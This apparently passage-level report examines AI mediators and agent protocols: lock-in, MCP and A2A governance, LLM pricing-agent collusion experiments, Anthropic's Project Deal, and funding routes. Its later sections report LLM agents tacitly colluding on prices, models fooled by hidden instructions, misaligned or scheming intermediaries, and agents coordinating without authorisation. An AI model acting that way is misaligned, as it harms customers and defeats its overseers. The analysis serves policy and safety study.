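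Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the main example, the QWERTY keyboard. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they found virtually no evidence that it is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. According to Puffert, the studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2–6% at most, though the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in a laboratory in 2009 whether markets get stuck with inferior products, and found no case in which one did.

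The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that lock-in does serious harm, but better evidence that early events can settle a standard, because Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's point about who taught typing. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) examined the keyboard's history using probability theory and search experiments, and found strong support for David's arguments.

British coal wagons are a stronger example of harm. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that replacing the railways' small, old wagons and the equipment around them would have cut operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24%. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. The wagons stayed in use until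 the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as convenient for coal users. Scott also did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the cost.

Two parts of the case for lock-in still hold despite the criticism. First, as Puffert emphasises, nobody can steer a market towards the better design before knowing which one that is. Second, the people who choose a design may not be the ones who gain from it. B's owner can recover its early losses only from its own customers, but sealed records protect members of the public who are not its customers. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy should therefore work fairly well for features that users value, and badly for those that protect outsiders.

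### Trading influence against knowledge

Early influence is of little use to a funder who doesn't know which design to back. This is the simplest form of the Collingridge dilemma. The Pólya urn, a small model that David also mentions, shows how influence and knowledge trade off.

In this model, each new adopter copies an earlier adopter chosen at random. If 6 out of 10 firms use mediator A, the next firm chooses A with probability 0.6. That choice will raise or lower A's share, but the expected change is zero, so A's expected final share equals its present share.

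Suppose a funder adds one adopter of A when N firms have already chosen and A's share is s. A's share rises by (1 − s)/(N + 1), to (sN + 1)/(N + 1), and its expected final share rises by the same amount. If A has half the market, the gain is 0.167 after 2 firms have chosen, 0.024 after 20 and 0.005 after 102.

Let q be the probability that the funder has backed the better design. A correct choice raises the better design's expected share and a mistake lowers it by the same amount, so the expected benefit is the gain above multiplied by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The values of q in the table are invented for illustration.

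| Adopters so far | Gain from one more adopter | Chance of backing the better design | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.52 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| 102 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.004 |

Acting at the middle date is best, but only if the funder learns enough while it waits. If q is below about 0.64 at 20 adopters, the funder would have done better to act at the start. By 102 adopters the funder has waited too long, because acting with complete certainty is then worth only 0.005, less than acting on an almost random guess at the start.

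Instead of waiting, the funder could run a quick trial of sealed records with a few firms. In the model, raising q from 0.52 to 0.60 while there are still only two adopters would give a benefit of 0.033, more than three times the best figure in the table. The trial might therefore be worth more than two years of watching the market, if the funder learns even a little from it about which design is better.

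The model's assumptions are crude:

- Firms copy each other without judging quality. If they can recognise the better design, it will gain ground anyway and the funder's help matters less.
- Nothing pushes the market towards a single winner. The shares settle at some fraction and stay there, whereas in David's generalised version, with unlimited increasing returns, one design eventually takes everything.
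- Every adopter has the same influence and costs the same to recruit. In practice, a retailer that brings thousands of suppliers with it can have far more influence than any one of them.
- Adopters never leave, and nobody can change a design after its release.

The last assumption matters most because it may understate late influence. If a developer or regulator can change a widely used design for everyone at once, the choice stays open long after one more adopter could affect which design wins. The protocols that AI agents already use offer a test of this.

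### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, in November 2024. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that by February 2026 developers were downloading MCP's Python and TypeScript software kits 97 million times a month and had published more than 10,000 servers that agents could connect to. The project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but under Arthur's model we would associate this kind of growth with lock-in.

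The Model Context Protocol's governance changed as the project grew. Its maintainers adopted a formal structure in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025), and Anthropic donated the protocol that year to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *A2A Joins AAIF* (Kelly, 2026) cites an Axios report that the foundation grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

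On 28 July 2026 the maintainers changed the core of the protocol. Previously, an agent's software had to open a session with one server and keep returning to it. Now each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any server in a pool can respond. Nate Barbettini, a contributor to the project, said in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* that the early design drew heavily on a protocol for programs on a single computer. The designers had evidently not foreseen how people would use MCP.

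The release also improved security. One program often deals with many servers, so an attacker may be able to confuse it about which login service has authorised it. According to Model Context Protocol's account of the release candidate (2026), such programs must now check the issuer's identity in the login service's reply. In a future version, they will be expected to reject replies that omit it. The maintainers say this protection takes little effort, and it is an example of a safety feature that they could introduce in stages long after launch.

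Users had to do much of the work of adapting to the new core. The Agentic AI Foundation warned that software that relied on sessions would need changes even with the updated kits. Advertising technology companies had to rebuild their servers, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). Real Python (2026) called the month of the change the most disruptive for MCP since its launch. The maintainers had given developers ten weeks between the release candidate and the final version to test the changes.

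MCP still lacks an important feature, agent identity. ITmedia's *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表 エージェンティックAI、非同期通信、セキュリティなど5つの重点分野を定義* (2026) explains that the protocol's authorisation process has assumed that a person grants permission in a browser. This doesn't suit an agent that works unattended or passes part of its job to another agent. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published 21 months after the protocol came out, lists agent identity among the priorities for future releases. An AI delegate that commits its user's money will need a feature like this, because the other side has to know whom it represents.

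### Agent2Agent and payments

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), its protocol for communication between agents, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in June (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026. Support can mean little more than a logo on a website, but some companies clearly rely on the protocol. Huawei, for instance, uses it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps.

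In A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A signature on the card lets others check whose agent it is. AI Central says the option to sign cards arrived in version 0.3, in July 2025, while the Agentic AI Foundation lists it as an addition in version 1.0, the first stable version, in March 2026. On either account, A2A had this feature within a year of its launch. Adding it before there was a stable version probably took much less work than MCP's later redesign, though nobody seems to have published how much work either took.

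Payments between agents are a newer field. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. AP2 authorises the payments, while the shopping and merchant agents use A2A to discuss products and prices. There is much less evidence on how widely these protocols are used, so choices such as who can reverse a mistaken payment may be more open than in the other two fields.

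### Whether the record shows lock-in

MCP's history suggests that wide adoption does not by itself fix a design. The maintainers replaced a basic part of MCP after 20 months, when thousands of servers already depended on it. They could do this because many developers rely on a few official software kits, so one group can change a lot of software by updating those kits. ITmedia notes that developers also increasingly have AI agents write MCP software for them. This probably makes conversion easier. Retraining was much harder for the typists David describes.

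The experience with MCP suggests that engineers can correct their mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could later add features that some users would oppose, such as protections for outsiders. Developers had been asking for MCP's new core, which makes large services easier to run. Few of them would ask for sealed records, and some would oppose them.

Future changes to MCP may also be slower. The maintainers must now wait at least twelve months after marking a feature for removal before they remove it, and they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm. They expect to add many new capabilities as optional extensions. This suits companies that want stability, but an optional extension is a poor way to stop collusion because firms that want to collude can leave it out.

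Meanwhile, the protocols themselves are becoming harder to replace. AI Central already describes the standards for connecting agents as all but settled, and A2A lost a rival when IBM's protocol merged with it. So the choice of protocol seems to be closing, while the features of each protocol can still be revised. In practice, influence over those features has shifted from individual adopters to the maintainers.

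### Signs that a choice is closing

A design choice is already closing when companies that prefer a different design start to offer the popular one. The typewriter makers reached this point between 1895 and 1905. For mediators, the equivalent would be a company that prefers sealed records but starts to sell a version without them because customers' software is built for that version.

Third-party spending on one version of a design is an earlier warning that the choice is closing. Typing schools, for example, taught QWERTY before it dominated the market. For AI mediators that keep no records, a funder could count the contract templates written for them, the procurement systems that connect to them, and the training courses that teach staff to use them.

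The funder can measure the cost of switching directly. The notebook entry *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* puts the threshold where that cost equals the present value of the new technology's gains. Suppose a retailer would save $200,000 a year if its suppliers used mediators with sealed records. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent saving of $200,000 a year is worth $2 million. If the retailer would have to pay $500,000 to convert everyone's systems, the choice is still open. If the price rises to $3 million, the choice has closed for the retailer. It may have closed much earlier for the suppliers, who would pay part of the bill and gain nothing, so the funder should ask each group separately what switching would cost and ask again about every six months.

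It also helps to check the rules for changing a standard, since a longer notice period, a promise of compatibility with old versions or a requirement for unanimous agreement makes later changes harder. A law can close a choice on the day it takes effect, but legislators usually publish a draft first, so a funder who follows drafts and consultations should have some months to object.

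## Comparing the harms of rival designs

Two sellers who fix a price through an AI mediator may both be delighted with it, because their customers bear the harm. A builder who compares designs by asking users what they think will therefore miss some of the worst effects. Four questions about each design help to find them:

1. Who can use it? A tool that only large firms can afford will mostly serve large firms.
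2. Whom can they use it against? The builder should list the people who would lose if the users got what they wanted, and estimate how much.
3. What does it hide, and from whom? Hiding a buyer's limit from the seller protects the buyer, but hiding a whole agreement from customers can leave them defenceless.
4. Can outsiders organise in response? They have to find out in time, reach each other, and have something useful to do, such as switching supplier or complaining to an authority.

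A small example shows why answering the second question requires numbers. Some drivers sell 1,000 airport transfers a week at their cost of $10 each, then use a mediator to agree on a price of $12, and sales fall to 900. The drivers gain $1,800 a week, while the customers lose about $1,900, made up of $1,800 in higher prices and $100 from trips they no longer take.

The builder could add a sealed record that a competition authority can open. Assume this would drive away 60% of the price-fixers but also 10% of the honest users, who gain $90 from each deal. If q is the share of deals that fix prices, the record does more good than harm when 0.6 × 1,900q is greater than 0.1 × 90(1 − q), which means when q is more than about 0.8%.

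That calculation ignores the drivers' gain. If a dollar to drivers counts as much as a dollar to customers, each price-fixing deal causes a net loss of only $100, and the record is worthwhile only if q is above about 13%. The percentages are invented, but two people who agreed on all of them could still choose different designs because they disagreed about how to weigh drivers' gains against customers' losses.

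### Partial coordination

In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that a world where everyone coordinates would be much better than one where everyone acts alone, but that each step toward it is not necessarily an improvement. When only some people can coordinate, they may gain at the expense of everyone else. His examples include sellers who raise prices together, lobbyists who bribe politicians, and citizens who sacrificed themselves for Germany or Japan in the Second World War.

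Outsiders often can't tell from an action whether a secret agreement was behind it. In one of Buterin's examples, three sellers would charge between $5 and $10 if they acted independently, depending on their costs, and between $8 and $13 if they colluded. A price of $8.75 is possible either way. A legal limit of $8 would punish honest sellers with high costs, so the authorities need evidence of how the sellers arrived at the price.

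Buterin also lists four barriers that make collusion harder than legitimate cooperation. People feel they are doing something wrong, they quarrel over how to split the gains, they fear that one of them will betray the rest, and outsiders organise against them. AI mediators could weaken all four. A manager who never discusses prices with a competitor may feel less guilty about a deal that an AI agent made. A good mediator finds a split that everyone accepts, confidential verification shows that nobody is cheating, and outsiders cannot respond to an agreement they don't know about.

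Binding contracts can also remove a protection that outsiders now have. Buterin considers three people who divide a pot of money by majority vote. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer A two-thirds and keep the rest. B can then win C over in the same way, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. This instability is tiresome, but it prevents anyone from being shut out permanently. If a mediator makes the first deal between A and B irrevocable, A can no longer accept C's offer. The fourth question therefore includes whether members of an agreement can leave it.

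Researchers who want AI systems to cooperate better accept that cooperative skill is dual use. Allan Dafoe and colleagues warned in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group and may also make AI systems better at deception and coercion. An agent that understands what the other side most wants can use that knowledge to propose a trade or make a threat. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues list three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Reducing miscoordination and conflict may increase collusion.

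### Collusion between sellers

The best field evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. In a summary with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four measures, such as the number of price changes a day, shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

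Stations that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make it look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology regardless of local conditions.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them adopted it, by almost 40%. After adopting, stations in these areas were also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. The margin results suggest that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have benefited stations without competitors.

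The study is limited because the researchers inferred adoption from prices and don't know whether competing stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any brand or software company.

Fast reactions can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two stations each earn $10,000 a month at high prices and $6,000 when they compete. A station that undercuts the other earns at a rate of $14,000 a month until the other responds. If the response takes a month, the station gains $4,000 once and then loses $4,000 every month afterwards. Undercutting is worthwhile only for an owner who values next month's profit at less than half of this month's, such as one who values it at 40%. That owner values tomorrow's profit at about 97% of today's, so if software responds within a day, one day's gain is too small to make up for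 the loss on every later day.

Language models can set high prices without special training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms an agent told to maximise long-term profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate or avoid price wars. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

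Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. When they repeated the goal of long-term profit instead, profits were close to a monopolist's. To test one explanation, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

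Real competitors use different software and have different information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied both in a simulated market, with agents based mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to care about long-term profit.

| Agents setting prices | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
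| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result on data is the most useful for a designer, since a mediator's builder decides who can see past prices. Differences between models offered much less protection, because the smaller model followed the larger one and prices stayed high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cautions against assuming that a mix of models will reliably break up collusion. Adding a third seller left customers worse off, although collusion did not last with five sellers.

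These markets are simplified, and the percentages would not carry over to real ones. But none of the agents had a private channel. A confidential mediator would let sellers exchange offers and check each other's sales, so the experiments may well understate how much a mediator could help a cartel.

### The law on pricing software

Competition law has been easier to apply to shared pricing software than to agents that arrive at high prices separately. Clark and Ershov explained in 2023 that competition authorities had concentrated on communication between competitors, so a firm that adopted pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries. Some economists want authorities to examine the pricing rules in the code instead.

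The biggest American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits by 2023, and the US Justice Department sued in 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only once it is 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues regard their result on data access as experimental support for the theory behind the case.

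Two states went further in late 2025. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

Courts have not treated every use of a shared tool as a conspiracy. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore the software's recommendations, and the appeal did not depend on a claim that they had pooled confidential data.

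Enforcers expect companies to understand their own agents. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also quote a law firm that advised companies in 2023 not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat publication as a way of communicating or tacitly colluding with competitors. A builder who wants to be open about a pricing tool may therefore have to overcome legal advice as well as commercial reluctance.

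The main lesson for mediators is that pooling clients' data is risky. A company that mediates for fifty travel sellers knows the lowest price each would accept. Even if it never shares these figures, using one model that learns from all fifty sellers to propose prices to each comes close to what the RealPage settlement would forbid. A design that keeps each negotiation's data separate avoids this, but its proposals are somewhat worse.

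### Unequal representation

The party with the weaker agent can end up worse off even when a mediator treats both parties identically. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the employee marketplace mentioned earlier, tested this with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell or buy, and at what prices. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend, and for a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system.

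Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees did not know about this difference, and learned which market was real only after answering a survey. The real market was one of the two all-Opus ones. Its agents struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

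Anthropic used the randomised markets to estimate how much a better model was worth. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
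| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so these gaps are roughly 12–13%. In the most striking case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having a weaker buyer because it doesn't hold the items constant.

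Instructions mattered much less than the model. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more or get significantly better prices, whether selling or buying. A user with a weak agent probably can't make up the difference by telling it to bargain harder.

The employees hardly noticed the gap. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But this scale may be a poor test. If its ends stood for the seller and the buyer, a weak agent that sold for too little and paid too much would have pushed the average in opposite directions, and the effects could have cancelled out.

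The other evidence on perception is also thin. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, as in this group, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six. The price gap is fairly well established, but the claim that people can't perceive it needs a larger study.

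The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues, and 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic notes that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial, and that the agents chose which deals to make, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus found better opportunities. A company with a large budget and no reason to be polite might exploit a weak agent far more.

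If people on the losing side don't complain, competition between sellers of agents won't correct the problem. A mediator's designer could do more, for example by offering both sides the same model or using a fixed price that no agent can influence.

### Manipulated or misaligned intermediaries

Forethought's essay mostly describes dangers from people misusing the tools. One reader replied that AI systems could be a danger too. If AI agents negotiate, arbitrate, audit and hold profiles of what everyone wants, an agent with its own aims, or anyone who manipulates such agents, can influence many decisions at once. Another reader, on Forethought's newsletter, thought power would go to whoever controls the layer where people reach agreements, much as it goes to the owners of financial infrastructure.

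Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the essay, agreed that there were significant concerns. He thinks manipulation by outsiders deserves attention now, but he is less worried about AI systems scheming against their users, because he thinks many of these tools could run on models not much stronger than today's and effective scheming would require significantly more capable ones. When asked whether people would keep using older models once much stronger ones existed, he said it was plausible. He also suggested running cheap old models in parallel with new ones and investigating any disagreement between them.

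The parallel check helps less if the models make the same mistakes. If each of two models is fooled by 10% of hidden instructions, and their errors are independent, only 1% fool both. But if 80% of the instructions that fool the new model also fool the old one, 8% fool both, and the old model adds little protection. Older models may also be easier to fool, as GPT-4o was in the marketplace experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

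Another reply raised a problem that using old models doesn't solve. A capable, misaligned AI might be better than people at working with simple, obedient systems, so filling the economy with them could give it more to exploit. Cotton-Barratt's answer deals fairly well with the risk that a mediator schemes, but less well with the risk that a stronger agent deceives it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had coordinated without authorisation in July, which makes it harder to put off dealing with this danger.

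Companies can manipulate customers without conspiring. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes Affonso's work on what he calls vertical tacit collusion, in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the same biases in customers' shopping agents. Each pursues only its own profit, but customers lose as if the two had agreed to do this.

### Fabricated evidence, coups and threats

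An AI auditor that accepts forged records is worse than no auditor, because it certifies them as genuine. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that it was the main reason he considers confidential verification the most technically challenging of the six technologies. He would want an auditor that investigates actively, perhaps with cameras and robots, since faking a whole world that stands up to repeated checks is much harder than faking a document. The reader objected that many disputes are about intentions or compliance, which cameras can't capture. The objection seems right for most contract disputes, but less so for counting the chips in a data centre.

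Forethought also lists coups among the possible harms. Plotters can already talk to each other easily, but their main difficulty is that any member may inform on the rest. If each member has a 5% chance of informing, a plot of 10 people has about a 60% chance of staying secret, and a plot of 50 has about an 8% chance. If confidential monitoring reduced each member's chance of informing to 1%, the plot of 50 would also have about a 60% chance of staying secret. Tools that let members of a secret group check on each other therefore call for particular caution.

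AI agents may also make more credible threats than people can. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's code before they act. This can help both sides, because each agent can cooperate on the condition that the other is programmed to do the same, even if they deal only once. But it also allows coercion. In the travel example, the seller would accept as little as $910 and the buyer would pay up to $1,000. If the seller's agent can prove that it is programmed to refuse anything below $990, the buyer does best to pay $990. If the buyer's agent can also prove that it will never pay more than $920, there is no deal.

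### A transparent facilitator and a confidential channel

The harms are easier to compare with two specific designs. The transparent facilitator runs a group discussion and publishes the summaries, proposals and final agreement, so that anyone affected can read them. The confidential channel takes each party's input privately, shows nothing to outsiders and keeps no records. The ratings in the table are judgements.

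| Harm | Transparent facilitator | Confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Fairly low, unless competitors use the published material to watch each other | High |
| Unequal representation | Moderate: fluent members can dominate the summary, but others can object | High: a party with a weak agent may never find out |
| Manipulated intermediary | Moderate: members can compare the summary with what they said | High: nobody can check what the mediator told the other side |
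| Fabricated evidence | Moderate: anyone who knows better can challenge it | High: only the mediator sees it |
| Coups | Very low | High if the channel also verifies loyalty |
| Coercive commitments | Moderate: threats are visible, but public ones are hard to withdraw | Moderate to high: victims cannot compare notes |

The facilitator does better on every row, but it can't handle every negotiation. *LLMs as trusted mediators* points out that when open negotiations fail, each side has still learned strategic information about the other, so even trying to reach an agreement can leave a side worse off. Rival AI laboratories might therefore refuse to discuss a joint pause through a public facilitator. If the choice is between a confidential channel and no agreement, the channel's risks could be worth taking.

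Openness can also help sellers collude. Clark and Ershov explain that German gas stations had to disclose their prices, which gave pricing software data to learn from and a perfect view of competitors. A facilitator that published each supplier's offers could help a cartel in the same way.

But secrecy sometimes protects outsiders. Buterin's example is the secret ballot, which hides each person's choice but not the total. Since voters can't prove how they voted, vote buyers can't be sure of getting what they paid for.

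A mediator could use a similar combination, hiding each party's limits and priorities, publishing that they had reached an agreement, and sealing the terms so that only an authority could open them. This would be nearly as useful to an honest buyer and seller as full confidentiality, but two sellers who wanted to fix prices would have to leave evidence that they had met. The comparison also suggests that a builder should require a separate reason for each secret instead of choosing between an open tool and a closed one.

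### Judging in advance whether a design favours defence

Forethought thinks the potential for misuse is low for transparent facilitation and for widely deployed charter tech. The table supports the first claim. The second depends on wide deployment, as Forethought recognises. A program that finds loopholes in a company's charter helps shareholders close them if everyone has it, but helps one faction seize control if only that faction has it. A builder therefore can't tell from the code alone whether a design favours defence, and has to consider its price, who will get it first and what the law requires.

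It is still partly predictable which groups a design will help. Small groups with a clear common interest already find each other and talk fairly easily, so tools that make discussion easier should mostly help large, scattered groups such as tenants or customers. Tools that reduce the fear of betrayal should do more for groups that need secrecy. This gives a reasonable first guess about a new design's harms, although witnesses against a violent employer also need secrecy, and a cartel can also use a tool that makes discussion easier.

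The behaviour of agents is much harder to predict, so the builder has to test it. Few people would have guessed that one extra sentence in an agent's instructions could bring profits close to a monopolist's, or that three sellers would overcharge more than two.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and a builder could do the same with a mediator. One team would play sellers and try to fix prices, with and without the tool. A second team would play customers and officials, with access only to what the real design shows outsiders. The builder should decide beforehand what counts as failure, for example a price increase of more than five percentage points that the second team misses more than half the time. A funder could make the grant depend on the result.

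Passing such a test is only provisional evidence. The sellers' team may be less inventive than a real cartel with millions of dollars at stake, and a better model can change the result even if the mediator stays the same. So the builder should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

A safe design also has to survive competition from less scrupulous rivals. One reader of Forethought's essay worried that an agent that always tells the truth and keeps its word would lose to a person who exaggerates or backs out, so people would either avoid honest agents or corrupt them. Cotton-Barratt replied that an honest agent can still withhold information, and that it can build a reputation no individual could match because other parties deal with it so often. That reputation helps only if others can recognise the agent and know that nobody has altered it. A design that depends on honesty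 therefore needs a reliable way to prove which agent is speaking, which the Model Context Protocol still lacks.

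## Choosing where to intervene

A foundation that wants AI mediators to keep sealed records has to work through somebody who builds mediators, runs tenders or passes laws. The table compares seven ways to do this. The times are judgements of how long it takes to get from the first grant or proposal to the first change in products that people use.

| Route | What it can change | Who controls it | Time | How it fails | How incumbents capture it |
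|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source reference version | Defaults, and the cost of copying a feature | Its maintainers, then anyone who adapts the code | 6–18 months | Nobody maintains it | A large company absorbs the code and drops the inconvenient parts |
| Tests and benchmarks | What makers measure and advertise | Whoever writes the tasks and the scoring | 3–12 months | Makers tune their agents to the test | Large companies pay for tests of what they already do well |
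| Public research funding | Work that no customer will pay for yet | Funding agencies and ministers | 1–4 years | Results never leave the laboratory | Grants go to companies that would have done the work anyway |
| Technical standards | How agents connect, identify themselves and keep records | Committees, with many company employees | 1–4 years | Disputed features become optional | Companies that can spare staff write the text |
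| AI developers' rules for agents | How candid an agent is and when it asks its user | A few AI companies | Weeks to months | The model ignores the rule, or the company drops it | The incumbent writes the rule |
| Purchasing and pilots | Any feature the buyer puts in the contract | Large buyers | 6–24 months | The pilot ends when its budget does | Tender conditions exclude new suppliers |
| Law | What every company must or may not do | Legislators, courts and regulators | 1–5 years or more | Products change faster than the rules | Lobbyists obtain rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow |

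The best place to intervene depends largely on who wants the feature. If users would like it but makers haven't built it, free code or a good test may be enough. If it protects outsiders but disadvantages users, as a sealed record does, someone must be able to reject products that lack it. Programmers who publish free code can't do this, but large buyers, governments and certification bodies can.

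### Free code and public tests

A reference version is a working product that shows how to build a feature and that anyone may copy. It mainly makes the feature cheaper to add. A start-up that would have to spend £300,000 to develop sealed records for its mediator will probably leave them out. If it can copy them in a fortnight, it may include them even though few customers asked for them. But if its customers dislike the records, the start-up can delete that code in an afternoon, and most open-source licences allow this.

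Maintainers of reference code also have little influence until many developers rely on it, as they do on the Model Context Protocol's official software development kits. A mediator is unlikely to become that widely used if the foundation that published it stops funding it, because cautious companies will avoid software whose security holes nobody is fixing.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a published score, is cheap and quick but can easily reward the wrong behavior. If Vaccaro and colleagues had ranked negotiating agents only by the value they kept, the agent that extracted its opponents' secrets would have come first, and other developers would have had a reason to copy it.

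### Britain's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme uses public money to fund code, tests and the theory behind them. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to develop tools that let AI agents deal securely with each other in untrusted environments while respecting their users' preferences.

The programme has three tracks. Tooling pays for open-source agents and components, at £200,000 to £2 million a project. ARIA's list of components includes negotiation engines, languages for contracts that cover logging and disputes, and a program that audits whether other software follows an agreed protocol. Fundamental Research covers work on mathematical guarantees, for example that one agent cannot hijack another through the messages it sends. The Arena is a competition in which rival teams attack the tools.

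ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's thesis, explains why ARIA wants to fund this work now. AI agents are becoming more capable and are acting more in the physical world. Two kinds of security technology are also becoming practical. Programmable cryptography lets people compute on encrypted data or prove that a computation was correct. Secure hardware can already do similar things, but with weaker guarantees. In ARIA's view, industry is concentrating on making agents capable and faithful to their users, which leaves room to work on how agents with competing aims can deal with each other. ARIA thinks researchers can make progress on this even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

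ARIA also argues that it should be the funder because it can bring together fields such as cryptography, game theory and robotics, and can run a neutral test that no AI laboratory or profit-making company could. Its third reason is that settings with many agents get too little attention compared with single agents.

The neutrality argument is convincing because a laboratory that ran the contest would be judging its own models. The claim that the work is neglected is weaker for negotiation. Anthropic, Microsoft and Cognizant have each built a market or mediator for AI agents, and Walmart adopted a negotiating agent in 2022. Public money for better bargaining therefore carries a real risk of displacing private work. That risk seems much smaller for mathematical proofs and for a test that rival companies would all accept.

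ARIA also wants agents to make contracts "without intermediaries," and warns that if two people's agents have to meet on a shared platform, the platform controls identity, rules and fees. Its funding therefore favours user-side agents over platform agents. The funding may do less for neutral mediators, which are also intermediaries, although they could use the same security tools.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects:

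- Dovetail, led by Samuele Marro, works on the automated design of rules for interaction, and is the closest to negotiation.
- A University of Edinburgh team is building an agent that reasons about the security of new multi-agent protocols.
- The RDI Foundation is developing and evaluating agents that audit and verify cryptographic protocols.
- A Cambridge professor and the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure.
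- Project HAMMER belongs to Multiscalar Intelligence.
- Another Cambridge team is embedding watermarks in robots' movements.
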